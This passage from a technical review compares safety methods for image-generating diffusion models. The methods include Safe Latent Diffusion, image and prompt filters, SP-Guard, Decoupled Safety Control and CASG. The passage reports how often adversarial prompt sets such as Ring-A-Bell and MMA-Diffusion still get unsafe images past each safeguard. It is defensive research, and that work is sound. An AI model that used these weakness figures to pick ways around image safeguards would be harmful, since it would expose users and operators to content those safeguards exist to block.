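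The table below uses "japanese body" as the risky prompt because measured results exist for it. Slightly more than 75 of 100 images showed nudity without guidance, and 12 did with the Strong setting. The experiment didn't include the checker, so the table assumes a filter that catches 80% of nude images and makes no false alarms.

| Safeguard | Images withheld | Nude images shown | Other images shown |
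|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Filter | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Guidance | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| Both | about 10 | about 2 | 88 |

The filter and guidance let through similar numbers of nude images, but guidance gives the user far more usable pictures. Used together, they let through about two nude images, and the filter withholds 10 images instead of the 60 it withholds on its own.

The "Both" row also assumes that the filter catches the same share of nude images after guidance as before. That may be too optimistic, because guidance could leave mainly the borderline cases, which are harder to classify. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its checker also rely on CLIP, so they may share some blind spots. A classifier built on a different model would work better alongside guidance.

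Safety guidance leaves many unsafe images for a filter to catch. When Li and colleagues ran Safe Latent Diffusion on their prompts for toxic images and used ImageGuard to judge the results, the share of safe images rose from 52.7% to 68.7%. For sexual content it rose from 39.1% to 81.9%, but for violence only from 42.8% to 55.9%. The Stable Diffusion software that applies this guidance also includes a checker. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it returns flagged images in a separate list, which an operator can review. Schramowski and colleagues advise running the checker alongside guidance in sensitive uses, and consider it suitable for warning users and holding back images. They did not use it to score their own experiments because of its "high false positive rate".

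Software can also check the prompt, before either guidance or an image filter is applied. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, proposes a check that resembles Stable Diffusion's checker but works on text. A small trained network compares the prompt's embedding with embeddings of forbidden concepts, and the software refuses the prompt if any similarity exceeds a threshold. This saves the computation needed to generate the image, but it can't catch an unsafe image that comes from a harmless prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore present their method as a complement to guidance and image filters.

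### Disclosure and censorship

The censorship that Schramowski and colleagues worried about would be hard to detect. For example, an operator could add "protest" to the safety concept, and users who asked for a picture of a city square would get one without demonstrators. A filter could suppress the same pictures, but users would notice the refusals. The team therefore has a good reason to ask operators to disclose what they suppress.

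The software reports the safety concept only to the operator, who still has to pass it on to users. Even then, users can't tell from a list of terms how the model interprets each one. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that what a model treats as inappropriate may reflect the social groups represented in its training data.

Stable Diffusion's checker has the opposite problem, because users can see when it refuses an image but aren't told its criteria. In the discussion of natolambert's text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detects besides nudity. The user argued that some people want to be sure certain things never appear, while others want to know whether the filter hides too much. Another participant passed the question to two colleagues, and the discussion ends there. Naming the categories would have answered the user without revealing the thresholds, though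 it would also have made the filter somewhat easier to study.

### What developers use now

Whoever runs an open model decides whether to use a filter or safety guidance. Hugging Face has deprecated its software for Safe Latent Diffusion but still offers it.

Commercial services can enforce their safeguards because they keep the model on their own servers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the fullest recent description of such safeguards. Before generation, a language model checks the request and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's rules. A second model, trained to reason about images, text and policy, then checks everything that goes into the image generator, including pictures the user wants to edit. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters harmful material out of the training data. The card does not mention steering away from a safety concept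 during generation.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst as percentages of prompts.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
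| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

For sexual content, the system depends almost entirely on blocking. In most other categories, it usually produced a safe picture. Among the prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 95% overall but only 78% in the wrongdoing category. The filter's own success rate may be lower, because the system stopped some of the blocked prompts before making an image. All the prompts were adversarial, so the test doesn't measure how often the system refuses harmless requests.

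The lack of guidance may have a technical reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's image generator of that time as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, whereas the earlier DALL-E models used diffusion. If the newer generators work the same way, they have no denoising steps where Safe Latent Diffusion could be applied. A filter could still check their finished pictures, because it works the same way however a picture was made.

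Filters were common in earlier services. Liu and colleagues reported that DALL-E 3 combined lists of forbidden words, a language model and an image classifier, and that Midjourney blocked prompts containing certain words. They noted that companies disclosed little about their safeguards.

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with instructions for adding it to a child safety system. Requests for other kinds of harmful images still get past commercial safeguards easily. Zhu and colleagues sent 669 requests for forged records, dangerous instructions and similar images to 11 recent generators, which refused an average of 2.45% of them. GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 5.38%.

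## SP-Guard and Decoupled Safety Control: adjusting the strength during generation

Operators of Safe Latent Diffusion have to pick one of its four settings before seeing any prompts. Stronger settings let fewer unsafe images through but also alter harmless ones. SP-Guard and Decoupled Safety Control try to avoid this choice by using the noise predictions to adjust the correction during generation.

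### What Safe Latent Diffusion gets wrong

Yu and Moon, who developed SP-Guard, have four objections to Safe Latent Diffusion. It caps the scale $m$ at 1, its mask covers harmless parts of the image, its scale grows where the prompt and the safety concept differ, and it uses one setting for every prompt. They call their analysis the first in-depth one, but Koulischer and colleagues had discussed the cap and the threshold a year earlier.

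Yu and Moon blame the cap for images that stay unsafe even at Max. Their explanation is partly consistent with the formula. With momentum and a guidance scale of 7.5, the effective limit at Max is 15 times the concept direction, but this limit is the same for a mildly suggestive prompt as for an extremely violent one.

They are right that the mask spreads. About half the elements pass the test even for an unrelated prompt, and nearly all pass at the Max setting. But their pictures of the mask overstate the effect, because the sampler multiplies the mask by the concept direction, so the correction is close to zero wherever that direction is close to zero.

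Correcting each element separately can even be an advantage when the threshold is low. When Koulischer and colleagues removed one class from a model that generates small images, Safe Latent Diffusion achieved a better FID than a negative prompt or their own method. It did so only at low levels of safety, for example when the forbidden class still made up 3% of the images, down from 10%. They suggest that Safe Latent Diffusion did better because it can remove details locally.

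Nearly every element that passes the test reaches the cap, so the objection to the growing scale, though correct, matters little in practice. The more serious problem is that the scale then barely indicates how unsafe an element is.

Yu and Moon argue against a single setting by showing one prompt for which Medium is enough and another that needs Max. These examples are hand-picked, but the original I2P test also suggests that one setting doesn't suit every prompt. At Max, only 9% of images were flagged overall, but the worst of 25 prompts had 60% flagged. Safe Latent Diffusion does respond to the prompt, because its mask depends on $e_p$, but it doesn't estimate how unsafe the whole image is likely to be.

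### A risk score from two directions

SP-Guard gets this estimate by comparing the prompt direction, $d_p = e_p - e_0$, with the concept direction, $d_s = e_s - e_0$:

$$\cos(d_p, d_s) = \frac{d_p \cdot d_s}{\lVert d_p\rVert\,\lVert d_s\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. Both directions are gradients of log probabilities, up to the same factor, so a positive cosine means that a small move towards the prompt also makes the latent fit the safety concept better.

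This comparison avoids the sign problem in Safe Latent Diffusion's test. Reversing the sign of one element of the latent reverses both directions at that element, so their product stays the same. In the earlier table of four elements, the products are 0.05, $-0.01$, 0.05 and $-0.01$, so each element now gets the same result as the one with its signs reversed.

The sampler averages the cosine over the first ten of 50 steps, separately for each safety concept $s_j$, and keeps the highest average as the risk score:

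$$P = \max_j \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{9} \cos(d_p, d_{s_j})$$

Taking the highest value lets a prompt for gore score high even if it is unrelated to the other concepts. However, each concept needs its own noise prediction during these steps. With seven concepts, the first ten steps would take nine predictions each and the other 40 would take three each, for a total of 210, compared with 150 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

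SP-Guard applies no correction until it has the score, so the guidance can't alter the latents being measured. But much of the composition may have settled by then, and the score stays fixed for the rest of the run. Choi and colleagues criticise similarity-based methods in general for ignoring how the image develops. This criticism applies to SP-Guard's score, but not to its mask, which the sampler recomputes at each step.

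### Where and how strongly SP-Guard corrects

From the eleventh step, each element has the weight

$$m = \lambda(t)\,\max(0, P)\,M$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is a schedule that sets the maximum strength and $M$ is the mask. The sampler subtracts $m(e_s - e_0)$ at the same place in the formula as Safe Latent Diffusion does, but without momentum.

The mask keeps the 10% of elements where the concept direction is largest in magnitude, about 1,638 of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. This rule comes from SEGA, an earlier method for editing images with text. The mask value $M$ is $1 + |\psi|$ for the kept elements and 0 for all others, where $\psi$ is the cosine between the two directions within a single cell of four numbers.

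The absolute value looks like a mistake. The formula doubles the correction for a cell where the prompt leads directly away from the safety concept ($\psi = -1$), just as it does for a cell where the two agree completely. Yu and Moon write the term as $\max(0, |\psi|)$, where the maximum has no effect, so they may have meant $\max(0, \psi)$.

The schedule $\lambda$ starts at 4 and drops to 1 in the later steps, though Yu and Moon don't specify when. They cite earlier findings that the text mainly influences the early steps and that scales of up to 1 don't cause visible artifacts.

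The next table shows the formula's results for the element used in earlier examples ($e_0 = 0.10$, $e_p = 0.30$, $e_s = 0.35$, $s = 7.5$), assuming that the mask keeps the element and $\psi = 0.5$. The two risk scores are illustrative.

| | Low risk, $P = 0.05$ | High risk, $P = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Guided value while $\lambda = 4$ | 1.04 | $-2.90$ |
| Guided value once $\lambda = 1$ | 1.46 | 0.48 |

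The prompt alone gives 1.60. Safe Latent Diffusion at Medium, without momentum, applies a correction of $-0.275$ regardless of the prompt's risk. SP-Guard corrects the low-risk image less than that, but corrects the high-risk image much more during the strong phase, when $\lambda$ is 4. In that phase, its weight exceeds 1, the cap in Safe Latent Diffusion, when $P(1+|\psi|)$ is above 0.25.

### How SP-Guard compares with Safe Latent Diffusion

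Yu and Moon tested SP-Guard on I2P and on three public sets of adversarial prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images, averaged over four classifiers. The figures in brackets are LPIPS distances from the unguided images, and the last row gives FID for harmless COCO captions.

| Test | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | SP-Guard |
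|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 25.16 | 14.68 (0.45) | 11.56 (0.45) | 9.97 (0.56) | 11.23 (0.39) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 78.51 | 72.70 (0.46) | 52.73 (0.47) | 33.83 (0.56) | 25.45 (0.51) |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.25 | 57.45 (0.44) | 52.18 (0.43) | 41.92 (0.54) | 48.58 (0.38) |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 27.20 | 19.77 (0.43) | 15.51 (0.44) | 13.36 (0.54) | 15.09 (0.40) |
| FID | 19.36 | 24.69 | 25.83 | 33.85 | 20.78 |

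On I2P, SP-Guard left 11.23% of images unsafe at an LPIPS of 0.39, while Max left 9.97% at 0.56. Max was also safer on two of the three adversarial sets. SP-Guard is therefore slightly less safe but changes images much less, except on Ring-A-Bell, where it did better on both measures.

LPIPS can be misleading on unsafe prompts, because a safeguard that does nothing gets a perfect score. Comparing SP-Guard with Strong is more informative, because their unsafe rates on I2P and UnlearnDiffAtk are almost the same. SP-Guard changed the images somewhat less on both benchmarks. Its advantage is larger on harmless captions, where its FID rose by 1.42, compared with 6.47 for Strong and 14.49 for Max. A risk score should have this effect, since harmless prompts get little correction.

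Yu and Moon also varied the maximum of $\lambda$ from 2 to 6 and tried a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. SP-Guard balanced safety and change to the image well in all these tests. They did not test the risk score and the mask separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Nearly half the images generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts were still unsafe, so SP-Guard is a weak defence against determined attackers.

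### Can early predictions reveal risk?

Yu and Moon don't report how well their score predicts which images will be unsafe. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that early predictions contain this information. They trained a small classifier on noise predictions from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,400 I2P prompts as harmful examples and 1,400 COCO captions as harmless ones. If the classifier flags a prediction, the software stops generating the image.

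At step 5 of 50, the classifier was right for 91.0% of new prompts from the same two sources. It was right 93.9% of the time in a test that paired adversarial prompts with captions, although its training data contained no adversarial prompts. Surprisingly, accuracy on the ordinary prompts then fell to 80.8% at step 15 and returned to about 90% only near the end of the run.

These figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. COCO captions describe everyday photographs in plain sentences, while I2P prompts come from users of an image generator and often name artists and styles. The classifier could score well partly by recognising the visual style that such prompts produce. Even on this easy comparison, it flagged 26% of the harmless captions when Yang and colleagues set it to catch 95% of harmful prompts at step 5. A false alarm would do less harm in SP-Guard, which adjusts the strength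 of a correction and still produces an image.

### Suppress, balance or release

*Decoupled Safety Control* proposes a method that makes a new decision at every denoising step. The paper argues that existing safeguards use the safety concept for too many purposes. They use the same text to specify what to avoid, detect whether it is present, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. This approach works less well when harmful and harmless content are closely mixed in the image.

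The new method is an addition to an existing safeguard. Attached to Safe Latent Diffusion, it uses the same three noise predictions and adds a further correction to the ordinary step. Let $g$ be a candidate for this correction and $h$ the preservation direction, which is the prompt's update after Safe Latent Diffusion has corrected it. The method calculates three quantities:

- Unsafe pressure, $\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(g,\,e_p-e_s)\big)$, is high when the candidate points the same way as the difference between the prompt's prediction and the safety concept's.
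- Preservation demand, $\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(h,\,e_p-e_0)\big)$, is high when the already corrected update still points towards the prompt.
- Overlap, $\max(0,\cos(g,h))$, is high when the candidate would change the image along the preservation direction.

A candidate is eligible if preservation demand is at least 0.80, overlap is at most 0.56, and the candidate covers enough of the latent. The method picks the eligible candidate with the highest unsafe pressure, and this choice determines which of three actions the sampler takes.

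To suppress, it applies the candidate in full. To balance, it first removes part of the overlap with the preservation direction:

$$g - \gamma\,\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{overlap}}{0.56}$$

The full formula also weights the candidate by region. If no candidate is eligible, the sampler releases, meaning it adds nothing and takes the ordinary step, so Safe Latent Diffusion still works.

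Suppose a candidate has a component of 1 unit along the preservation direction and a component of 2 units at right angles to it. The overlap is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ and $\gamma$ is 0.80. Balancing cuts the first component to 0.20 and leaves the second at 2, so the image still moves away from the unwanted content but loses less of the requested content.

Finally, the method scales the added correction towards the length of Safe Latent Diffusion's own correction, using a factor between 0.98 and 1.28. After 72% of the run, it gradually reduces the added correction by up to 85%. In a 50-step run, the reduction begins at step 36 and reaches its maximum at about step 48.

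The name "unsafe pressure" is a little misleading because the quantity is a cosine, which ignores length. It measures how well a correction is aimed, not how much unsafe content the latent contains. The scaling factor can't vary much, so most of the adaptation must come from how the correction is chosen and constructed.

Rebuilding the method would be difficult because the paper doesn't include code or give formulas for the candidate corrections or the map of regions they cover. The formula for the three actions also uses the label "sup" for both suppressing and balancing.

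### Results on adversarial prompts

The main test used the same three sets of adversarial prompts and the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It included two methods that change the model's weights. ESD fine-tunes the network to steer away from a concept, and RECE directly edits the matrices that connect the text to the image. The test also combined the control method with SAFREE, a safeguard that alters the prompt's embedding. The first three columns give the percentage of images that a nudity detector flagged.

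| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 42.2 | 62.8 | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7 | 28.4 | 65.1 | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with control | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
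| SAFREE with control | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

On Ring-A-Bell, the success rate of attacks fell from 79.7% without a safeguard to 48.1% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 8.9% with the control added. This version of Ring-A-Bell has only 79 prompts, so 8.9% is about seven images, and the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. The MMA-Diffusion result comes from 1,000 prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 14.7% to 19.2%. Five PhD students who rated those images without knowing which method produced them judged 15.3% unsafe, close to the detector's figure.

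Both weight-editing methods beat plain Safe Latent Diffusion on all three sets but lost to Safe Latent Diffusion with control. ESD kept FID close to that of the original model, while RECE raised it by almost nine points.

Image quality results were mixed. Adding control to Safe Latent Diffusion improved FID, but the CLIP score fell from 29.28 to 28.65, so the images matched their captions slightly less well. With SAFREE, FID was better than without any safeguard, but the images themselves may not be better, because FID can also improve when images only become more varied.

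On CoPro, the set with seven categories of harm, the benefit was much smaller. With Safe Latent Diffusion, control reduced the share of flagged images from 17.0% to 13.1%, or from 18.3% to 11.9% when judged by human raters. For violence, the rate fell only from 21.7% to 19.0%. The method's success against nudity is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of harm.

Adding the control to SAFREE took little extra computing time, increasing the time per image by 0.16 seconds from 4.94 seconds. The combination also reduced the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 3 from 27.8% to 3.8%.

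These figures can't be compared with SP-Guard's, because neither paper tested the other's method and their evaluation methods differed. Yu and Moon averaged four classifiers, while the Decoupled Safety Control paper used one nudity detector for its main results.

### Safe images that no longer fit the prompt

A nudity detector counts a picture of an empty room as a success, even if the prompt asked for a portrait. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to sort images into four groups. The table shows the results on Ring-A-Bell as percentages.

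| Method | Safe | Partly nude | Fully nude | Not relevant to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11.4 | 10.1 | 74.7 | 3.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 19.0 | 16.5 | 60.8 | 3.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 32.9 | 24.1 | 31.6 | 11.4 |
| ESD | 48.1 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| RECE | 51.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| ASCG | 39.2 | 44.3 | 8.9 | 7.6 |

RECE produced no fully nude images, but almost half its images were irrelevant to the prompt. On the other two prompt sets, its share of irrelevant images was below 9%. Safe Latent Diffusion also produced more irrelevant images at its Max setting than at Medium, and nearly a third of its images at Max were still fully nude. Kil and colleagues did not test SP-Guard or Decoupled Safety Control, so some of Decoupled Safety Control's low rates could also come from irrelevant images. Its CLIP scores don't rule this out, because they were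 measured on harmless prompts.

### Which parts make the difference

The control paper tested its components only with SAFREE and only on MMA-Diffusion. Each test replaced one stage with SAFREE's normal behaviour and left the others in place:

| Stage replaced | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (full method) | 16.7% |
| Collecting evidence from the current step | 39.4% |
| Calculating pressure, demand and overlap | 41.9% |
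| Choosing among the three actions | 45.2% |
| Constructing the correction | 46.2% |
| Setting its strength and fading it out | 49.2% |
| All (SAFREE alone) | 60.1% |

Replacing any one stage loses more than half of the improvement over SAFREE alone, so the stages depend heavily on each other. The last stage matters most, but the test doesn't separate the effects of strength and timing. No such test exists for Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses different evidence and corrections.

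Kil and colleagues tested a simpler adjustment, ASCG, which uses a classifier trained on noisy latents and corrects the image only at steps where the classifier detects nudity. It also concentrates the correction on the regions responsible. On Ring-A-Bell, the share of images that were safe or only partly nude was 64.6% with neither feature, 67.1% with step selection alone, 74.7% with region selection alone and 83.5% with both. On the other two sets, step selection alone slightly lowered the share. At least in this method, selecting steps helps little unless the sampler also selects regions.

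## Conflict-aware guidance: several kinds of harm at once

SP-Guard and Decoupled Safety Control adjust how the sampler steers, but the text it steers away from can matter even more. Safe Latent Diffusion's standard safety concept lists 20 terms for many kinds of harm. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues found that this full list can protect much less than a text naming only the relevant harm.

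The experiment used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a test set for video generators, to generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Safe Latent Diffusion. NudeNet classified the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16 classified those from the violent ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful images for each safety concept.

| Safety concept | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
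|---|---|---|
| None (no guidance) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

When the safety text listed all categories, nearly half the sexual prompts still produced nudity, 15 times the share when it named only sexual content. The full list worked far better on violent prompts, although "violence" alone left less than half as many harmful images. Every safety text reduced harmful images from violent prompts, including the one that named only "sexual content".

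Steering away from hate seems to have increased nudity, but the rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is only 26 images. Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with other word lists, with Stable Diffusion 3 and with SAFREE, the safeguard that alters the prompt's embedding. These are the results for sexual prompts:

| Set-up | No safeguard | Hate | Sexual content | Both | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
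| Standard 20 terms | 67.2 | 72.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| Seven category names | 67.2 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 42.9 |
| 42 more specific terms | 67.2 | 67.4 | 2.8 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| SAFREE | 67.2 | 72.6 | 32.6 | 41.0 | 63.0 |

Naming only the relevant harm worked best every time. Its advantage over listing every harm ranged from 10 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 3 to 46 with the standard terms. The increase from "hate" disappeared in two of the five set-ups. For violent prompts, "violence" alone also beat the full list every time, but by less than 8 points.

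### Directions that conflict and directions that cancel

Xiang and colleagues give two causes, which are easiest to see with a latent of two numbers. Suppose the concept directions are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ for sexual content and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ for hate, both of length 1.

Subtracting $g_1$ changes the noise prediction by $(-1, 0)$, directly away from sexual content. Subtracting $g_2$ changes it by $(0.6, -0.8)$, which moves it away from hate but also 0.6 units towards sexual content. Guidance against the wrong harm can therefore make an image more harmful. Xiang and colleagues call this directional inconsistency.

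If the sampler subtracts the average of the two directions, $(0.2, 0.4)$, the correction against sexual content shrinks from 1 to 0.2 because the two directions partly cancel. This is called directional attenuation. It can also happen when the directions don't oppose each other. If hate were $(0, 1)$, at right angles to sexual content, averaging would still halve the correction. With seven directions at right angles to one another, averaging would reduce each correction to a seventh of its original size.

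To look for inconsistency in the real model, Xiang and colleagues calculated a direction for each category at several denoising steps. They plotted these directions in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Some arrows overlapped, others pointed in opposite directions, and the arrangement changed between steps. The plot is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first. The remainders then add up to zero, so some arrows have to oppose others even if the original directions were all similar.

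For attenuation, they computed a "retention ratio" for each category $k$ at each step. Their formula simplifies to the cosine between the combined direction and the category's own:

$$\frac{g_{\text{all}} \cdot g_k}{\lVert g_{\text{all}}\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

On sexual prompts, the ratios fluctuated during denoising, and the one for sexual content was notably low. But these ratios are cosines, which ignore length, so they don't measure how much of the correction's strength remains. In the example with the average $(0.2, 0.4)$, the ratio for sexual content is 0.45, although only 0.2 of the original correction remains.

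Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, found that categories of harm are mostly unrelated in text embeddings. They embedded 30 terms for each of the seven categories and compared the main directions in which the terms varied. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, pairs of harm categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless topics and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. The low overlap fits dilution better than outright opposition, though directions in the text encoder may not behave like those in the latent.

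### Why listing words is not adding vectors

The vector example is only an analogy, because Safe Latent Diffusion makes one noise prediction for the whole list of categories and never adds or averages their separate directions. The text encoder and the network aren't linear, so the resulting direction can be far from the average of the seven category directions.

A long list may dilute a term more directly through cross-attention. The attention weights add up to 1, so each extra term can reduce the share that goes to "nudity". That share depends on the surrounding words as well as their number. For example, only six terms in the 42-term list concern sex, a smaller proportion than in the standard list, yet the 42-term list left far fewer nude images.

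When Xiang and colleagues replaced the standard terms with synonyms, the share of harmful images on a larger set of 3,443 T2VSafetyBench prompts fell from 25.2% to 14.8%. The synonyms covered the same categories, so conflict between categories can't be the only problem with the standard list.

### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues propose Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), which gives each category its own text. At every denoising step, the network makes a noise prediction $e_i$ for each category, as well as the usual $e_p$ and $e_0$. The sampler then selects the category whose concept direction is most similar to the prompt direction:

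$$i^* = \arg\max_i \cos(e_i - e_0,\; e_p - e_0)$$

Conflict-aware guidance uses $e_{i^*}$ as the safety-concept prediction $e_s$ in Safe Latent Diffusion and leaves the rest of that method unchanged, including the mask and momentum. It chooses $i^*$ again at the next denoising step.

In the two-dimensional example, a prompt direction of $(0.9, 0.1)$ has a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for sexual content and $-0.51$ with the direction for hate. The sampler therefore subtracts the full direction for sexual content and none of the direction for hate.

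SP-Guard uses the same cosine to set the strength of its correction, but CASG uses it only to rank the categories. Some category always ranks first, even for a landscape, so CASG does not spare harmless images from correction. On 1,000 COCO captions, Safe Latent Diffusion at Max had an FID of 52.11 without CASG and 52.00 with it.

### Results and cost

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Max setting and four prompt sets. The table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged. In two variants, a language model (GPT-4o or QwenGuard) read the prompt and picked one category before generation.

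| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| With GPT-4o's category | 11.6 | 12.3 | 20.1 | – |
| With QwenGuard's category | 14.0 | 21.1 | 23.3 | – |
| With CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

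CASG improved both safeguards on all four sets. The largest gain, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, depends heavily on the wording of the standard list. With the synonyms, CASG lowered the rate by only 4.2 points, from 14.8% to 10.6%. An operator could get about two thirds of the 15.4-point gain just by rewording the list.

Choosing the harm category with GPT-4o worked nearly as well as CASG on T2VSafetyBench but made Safe Latent Diffusion worse on Unsafe Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues blame misclassified prompts and keeping the category fixed during generation. They didn't test a version that picks the category once by cosine similarity and keeps it, so it's unclear how much updating the category at every step contributes.

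With seven categories, each step requires nine noise predictions instead of three. Generating an image on an H100 processor took 10.3 seconds, compared with 4.0 for plain Safe Latent Diffusion, and each additional category added about a second. With SAFREE, the extra time was 0.08 seconds, because the choice depends on the prompt's embedding and needs no extra noise predictions.

Park and colleagues tested CASG on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts for nudity. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Safe Latent Diffusion from 64.6% to 48.1%, but raised the rate for SAFREE from 27.8% to 72.2%. SAFREE with CASG removes only one category from the embedding, so choosing the wrong one could leave the sexual content untouched, though Park and colleagues don't report which categories it chose.

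### Why the full list did well on I2P

In the original I2P test, the same 20 terms cut the share of flagged images from 39% to 9% at the Max setting. Xiang and colleagues also saw a large drop on I2P, from 42.2% to 12.7%, so the newer model and the settings explain little of the contrast with the 48.8% above. *DiSCO* (2026) likewise describes Safe Latent Diffusion at Max as the closest to safe output of the four safeguards it tested on I2P.

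The prompts matter more. Without guidance, 67.2% of T2VSafetyBench's sexual prompts, which include openly pornographic requests, produced nudity. Schramowski and colleagues found a rate of 35% for I2P's sexual prompts. I2P's overall figure also averages over seven categories, which hides a weakness in one of them.

That weakness shows up when the I2P results are split by category. Xiang and colleagues' percentages imply that plain Safe Latent Diffusion left about 15.7% of images from sexual prompts harmful, and that CASG cut this to 6.1%. For harassment, the rate barely changed, from about 10.2% to 10.1%.

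Xiang and colleagues also defined nudity differently, counting any exposed body part that NudeNet detected with a probability above 0.5, not only genitalia. This difference probably helps explain why the original test found only 6% for sexual content at Max.

Naming a single harm isn't always better, however. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting on 60 I2P prompts per category, once with only the matching concept and once with all seven. A vision-language model judged the images, and those that no longer fitted the prompt counted as failures. The table gives the percentage of successes.

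| Category | No safeguard | Matching concept | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.3 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| Violence | 36.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Illegal activity | 31.7 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| Hate | 25.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Shocking images | 15.0 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| Harassment | 25.0 | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| Self-harm | 43.3 | 5.0 | 23.3 |
| Average | 35.0 | 39.5 | 44.3 |

The matching concept did better than the full list for sexual content and violence, but by only five and four images, while the full list did better in three other categories by 10 or 11 images each. Harassment has no single typical appearance, so the model may recognise it only with related terms such as "violence". For self-harm, both versions did worse than no safeguard, perhaps because many images lost their connection to the prompt.

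### When an image contains two harms

CASG steers away from only one category per step, so a picture that is both violent and sexual is directly corrected for only one at a time. In the two-dimensional example, let the prompt direction be $(0.2, 0.8)$, which leans towards both hate and sexual content. Hate has the higher cosine, 0.63 against 0.24, so the sampler subtracts the hate direction, $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The result is $(0.8, 0)$, so the component towards sexual content has grown from 0.2 to 0.8.

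The sampler may switch to steering away from sexual content at a later step, once that category has the highest cosine. Momentum also helps, since at Max the running average keeps applying the previous category's correction for several steps after a switch. But if one harm has a slightly higher cosine throughout, the sampler never steers away from the other. The first experiment suggests this may leave little protection, because steering away from "violence" alone still allowed nudity for 59.4% of the sexual prompts. Xiang and colleagues didn't separately test images with two harms.

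Park and colleagues criticise the choice of a single category and propose CALM, which can act on up to three. They pair each unsafe term with a harmless counterpart, such as "corpse" with "mannequin". CALM selects a category if the prompt's embedding is closer to that category's unsafe terms than to their counterparts, and leaves the image alone if no category qualifies. It then makes the smallest change to each token's vector that meets the limits for all selected categories together, so correcting one harm can't undo the correction for another. During the first 30% of denoising steps, it also reduces the part of the prompt direction that points towards the selected harms.

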